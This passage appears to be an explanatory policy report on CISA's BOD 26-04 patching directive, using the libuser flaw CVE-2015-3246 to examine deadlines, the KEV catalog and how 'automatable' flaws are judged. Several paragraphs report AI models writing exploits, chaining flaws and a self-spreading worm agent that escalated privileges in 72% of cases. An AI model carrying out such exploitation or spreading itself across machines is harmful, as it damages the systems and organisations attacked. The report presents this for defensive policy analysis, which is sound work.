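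CVE-2015-3246 is a flaw in libuser, a Linux program that manages user accounts. Someone who already has an account on the machine can use it to disrupt the system or, combined with a second flaw, to gain greater rights, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2015-3246* (2015). Someone on the internet without an account can't use it. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on August 26, 2026, and set a deadline of September 9, according to SOCRadar's *CVE-2015-3246*.

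Until August 26, the directive would have let an agency leave this flaw on an internal server until the next upgrade, assuming CISA considered it not automatable. Yet a working exploit for gaining administrator rights had been public since at least 2018. The directive draws on SSVC, a method of ranking flaws that normally distinguishes between those with no known exploit, those with a public exploit and those that attackers are using. The directive replaces these three categories with a check of whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, so publishing an exploit doesn't by itself shorten the deadline.

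The listing changed the deadline on an internal server from the next upgrade to 14 days. On a public web server, the deadline would be 14 days if the flaw gives partial control, or three days with a check if it gives total control. It isn't obvious which level of control applies, because the flaw gives greater rights only when combined with another flaw.

A single date in the catalog can't reflect these differences between machines, so CISA tells organisations in the entry to work out each machine's exposure themselves. GajShield's *CISA Adds Six Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to Catalog* notes that two other flaws added the same day, in Microsoft's SQL Server database and Citrix's NetScaler network equipment, had a three-day deadline.

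Shortening the deadline for a local flaw when the machine is on the internet makes sense because an intruder who gets onto a public server through one flaw may need a second, local flaw to take it over. The GeoServer intruders tried an old Linux exploit for this purpose in 2024.

The directive is weaker for internal machines with a flaw like this one. If attackers can't automate the exploit, the agency doesn't have to check for a break-in, even if the flaw gives them total control. But anyone who exploits a local flaw on an internal server must already be inside the network, so a check would be particularly useful.

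AI may have played a part in the attacks behind this listing. SOCRadar's coverage of the flaw includes an August 20 Cisco Talos report whose title describes a Chinese-speaking group that "integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations". CISA listed the flaw six days later. The listing doesn't establish whether an AI agent or a person used the exploit.

### What the directive changed and why

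BOD 26-04 replaced BOD 19-02, which covered flaws in internet-accessible systems, and BOD 22-01, which covered flaws in the KEV catalog. Tenable says BOD 22-01 gave agencies 14 days to fix newer KEV-listed flaws and six months to fix older ones, regardless of which machines had them. SecurityWeek notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

The old directives set no fixed deadline for internal flaws outside the KEV catalog, though agencies may have had their own policies. Letting some of these flaws wait therefore doesn't relax the directives, and CISA has added a 60-day limit for the automatable ones. KEV-listed flaws on internal machines get no more time than before, and an old one like the libuser flaw gets 14 days instead of six months.

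CISA cites AI as one reason for the change. The directive warns that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. Butera told reporters that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks to patch systems that can be autonomously exploited".

Both statements are about how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw. Under the earlier formula, faster exploitation is a reason for shorter deadlines everywhere, but it doesn't change which machine to patch first. CISA therefore needs a different reason for giving internal machines more time.

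That case, according to Paubox, is that intruders inside a network mostly don't need product flaws because they can use legitimate administrative tools and stolen credentials, a practice called "living off the land". CISA wants agencies to counter this with segmentation, secure settings and phishing-resistant logins. The breach records and red-team tests described earlier support CISA on this point, but most predate the AI models that became good at writing exploits in 2026.

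None of these deadlines apply to national security systems or to some military and intelligence systems, so they don't cover the NSA's classified network, which had the PHP-related outages in November.

### Whether agencies can patch in three days

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports the patching figures that CISA used to justify the change. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix one completely rose to 43 days. That median presumably covers only flaws that were eventually fixed, since fewer than half were. Even so, 43 days is about 14 times the new three-day limit.

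Verizon's figures cover organisations in general, most of which never had to follow CISA's directives. They are good evidence that patching is slow and getting slower, but weaker evidence that the old federal deadlines failed. Comparing federal completion rates before and after December 7 would be a much better test.

CISA expects the three-day group to be small. It found that 1% of vulnerabilities at one large civilian agency fell into this group and that about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Butera said agencies could therefore spend less time on minor flaws and more on urgent ones. He told reporters that CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because agencies could meet that deadline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*.

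Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA and now works for runZero, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch this fast, according to CyberScoop. He also expects CISA to set three-day deadlines frequently. CISA had already set 31 of them when runZero published its comments on the directive.

Beardsley's prediction and CISA's 1% could both be right. CISA counted every copy of every flaw on one agency's machines, while Beardsley was describing how often an urgent new flaw appears. An agency might have very few flaws with a three-day deadline in its backlog and still have to set other work aside for new ones several times a month.

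When a KEV-listed flaw needs a forensic check, CISA's guidance has agencies identify the affected machines within two hours of the listing, preserve evidence within a day, start analysing it on the second day and write a report by the end of the third. Staff have to collect the evidence before they patch, because restarting a machine erases whatever is in its memory. Tenable says exploited flaws usually give attackers total control, so it expects these checks to be routine.

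A three-day deadline may also be too long. Mythos Preview wrote a complicated Linux exploit in less than a day, so an attacker with a similar model might have two days or more to use an exploit before the deadline. But a shorter deadline would help only if agencies could meet it, and a rushed patch can take down the service it was supposed to protect. For the most exposed systems, restricting access for a day or two while staff test the patch may be safer than requiring the patch within hours.

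### The dispute over deferring internal flaws

Dataminr's *Beyond BOD 26-04* objects that the directive judges each flaw separately, while attackers combine them. One minor flaw might get an intruder onto a server and a second might lead to a more valuable machine, though neither would be urgent by itself. Dataminr sells the kind of threat intelligence the paper recommends, but AI models have already shown in tests that they can chain several flaws together.

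Deferred flaws also pile up. Suppose an internal server gets one new deferrable flaw a month and its next rebuild is three years away. It would have 36 open flaws by the end. If an intruder's model could exploit each with a 5% chance, independently of the others, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of them worked. With a 60-day limit, the server would have only about two open flaws at a time and the chance would be about 10%. (The 5% is borrowed from Mythos Preview's results on known flaws with standard defences on, and newer models do better.)

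The directive's deadlines also don't depend on what a machine is for or what it connects to. An internal server that manages every account in an agency gets the same deadline as one that hosts the canteen menu. SSVC normally includes a question about how important a system is to the organisation's work, and Netzer recommends that agencies add it back. They can do so because CISA's deadlines are maximums.

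Supporters of the directive point out that staff time is limited. If every flaw is urgent, a team may spend its week on the easiest fixes and leave a web server that anyone can attack unpatched. Using the earlier illustrative numbers, the exposed flaw is still about four times as risky as the internal one after AI has improved every step of an attack, so it should nearly always be patched first.

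The critics' argument supports limiting how long an internal flaw can wait more strongly than it supports patching it in three days. In the example above, a one-year limit would cut the maximum number of open flaws from 36 to 12 and the chance that at least one worked from 84% to 46%. That's still high, so an agency might set a shorter limit for servers that manage accounts and a longer one for the server that hosts the canteen menu. Installing the extra patches would also take time away from fixing passwords and permissions, which have so far been more useful to intruders than internal flaws.

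### Whether "automatable" should be reassessed

For internal machines, the patching deadline depends heavily on whether attackers can automate an exploit. If they can, agencies must patch flaws outside the KEV catalog within 60 days instead of at the next upgrade. For KEV-listed flaws that give total control, the deadline drops from 14 days to three, and the rule adds a forensic check. If CISA classed every flaw as automatable, no flaw could wait for the next upgrade.

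FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme, requires cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence otherwise (FedRAMP, 2026). A provider may not have to fix a flaw fully if it changes the system so that the flaw is no longer automatable or reachable from the internet.

The same assumption would create a lot of work for agencies. An agency with 100,000 open vulnerabilities that could otherwise defer 60% of them would have to fix those 60,000 within 60 days, or 1,000 a day. One update often fixes the same flaw on many machines, so the workload would be smaller than that figure suggests, but it would still compete with urgent patches. The assumption would also make the answer to the question the same for every flaw, so the question would not help agencies rank them.

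Some existing answers are probably out of date, though. An assessor might have answered no because a person had to adapt the exploit to each target, which AI agents can now sometimes do. The self-spreading worm agent succeeded in 44% of its attempts, but it's unclear whether that counts as "reliably", because CERT/CC's definition doesn't set a minimum success rate.

The definition also doesn't specify where the attacker starts. A local flaw like the one in libuser looks hard to automate from the internet, because the attacker first needs access to the machine. But the exposure question already accounts for how hard an internal machine is to reach, so answering no to the automation question for the same reason counts that protection twice. If CISA assumed that the attacker already had a foothold, more local flaws would probably qualify as automatable. The worm agent succeeded at local privilege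 escalation in 72% of cases.

CISA could review flaws one at a time, starting with those that give total control of common internal software. It could give an AI agent a foothold in a test network, record how often the agent exploits each flaw without help, and publish the success rate it considers reliable. Tenable notes that deadlines shift as soon as CISA changes an answer, so these reviews wouldn't require a new directive.

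Many flaws may not have a CISA assessment for agencies to review. CISA says it publishes assessments for every catalogued flaw, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found them for only 45.8%. His company, VulnCheck, sells assessments that fill the gap. GuidePoint Security reports that the deadline defaults to 60 days when CISA's data are missing. That default could shorten the deadline for an internal flaw that could otherwise wait for years, but it would extend the deadline from three days to 60 for an automatable flaw that gives attackers total control of a public website.
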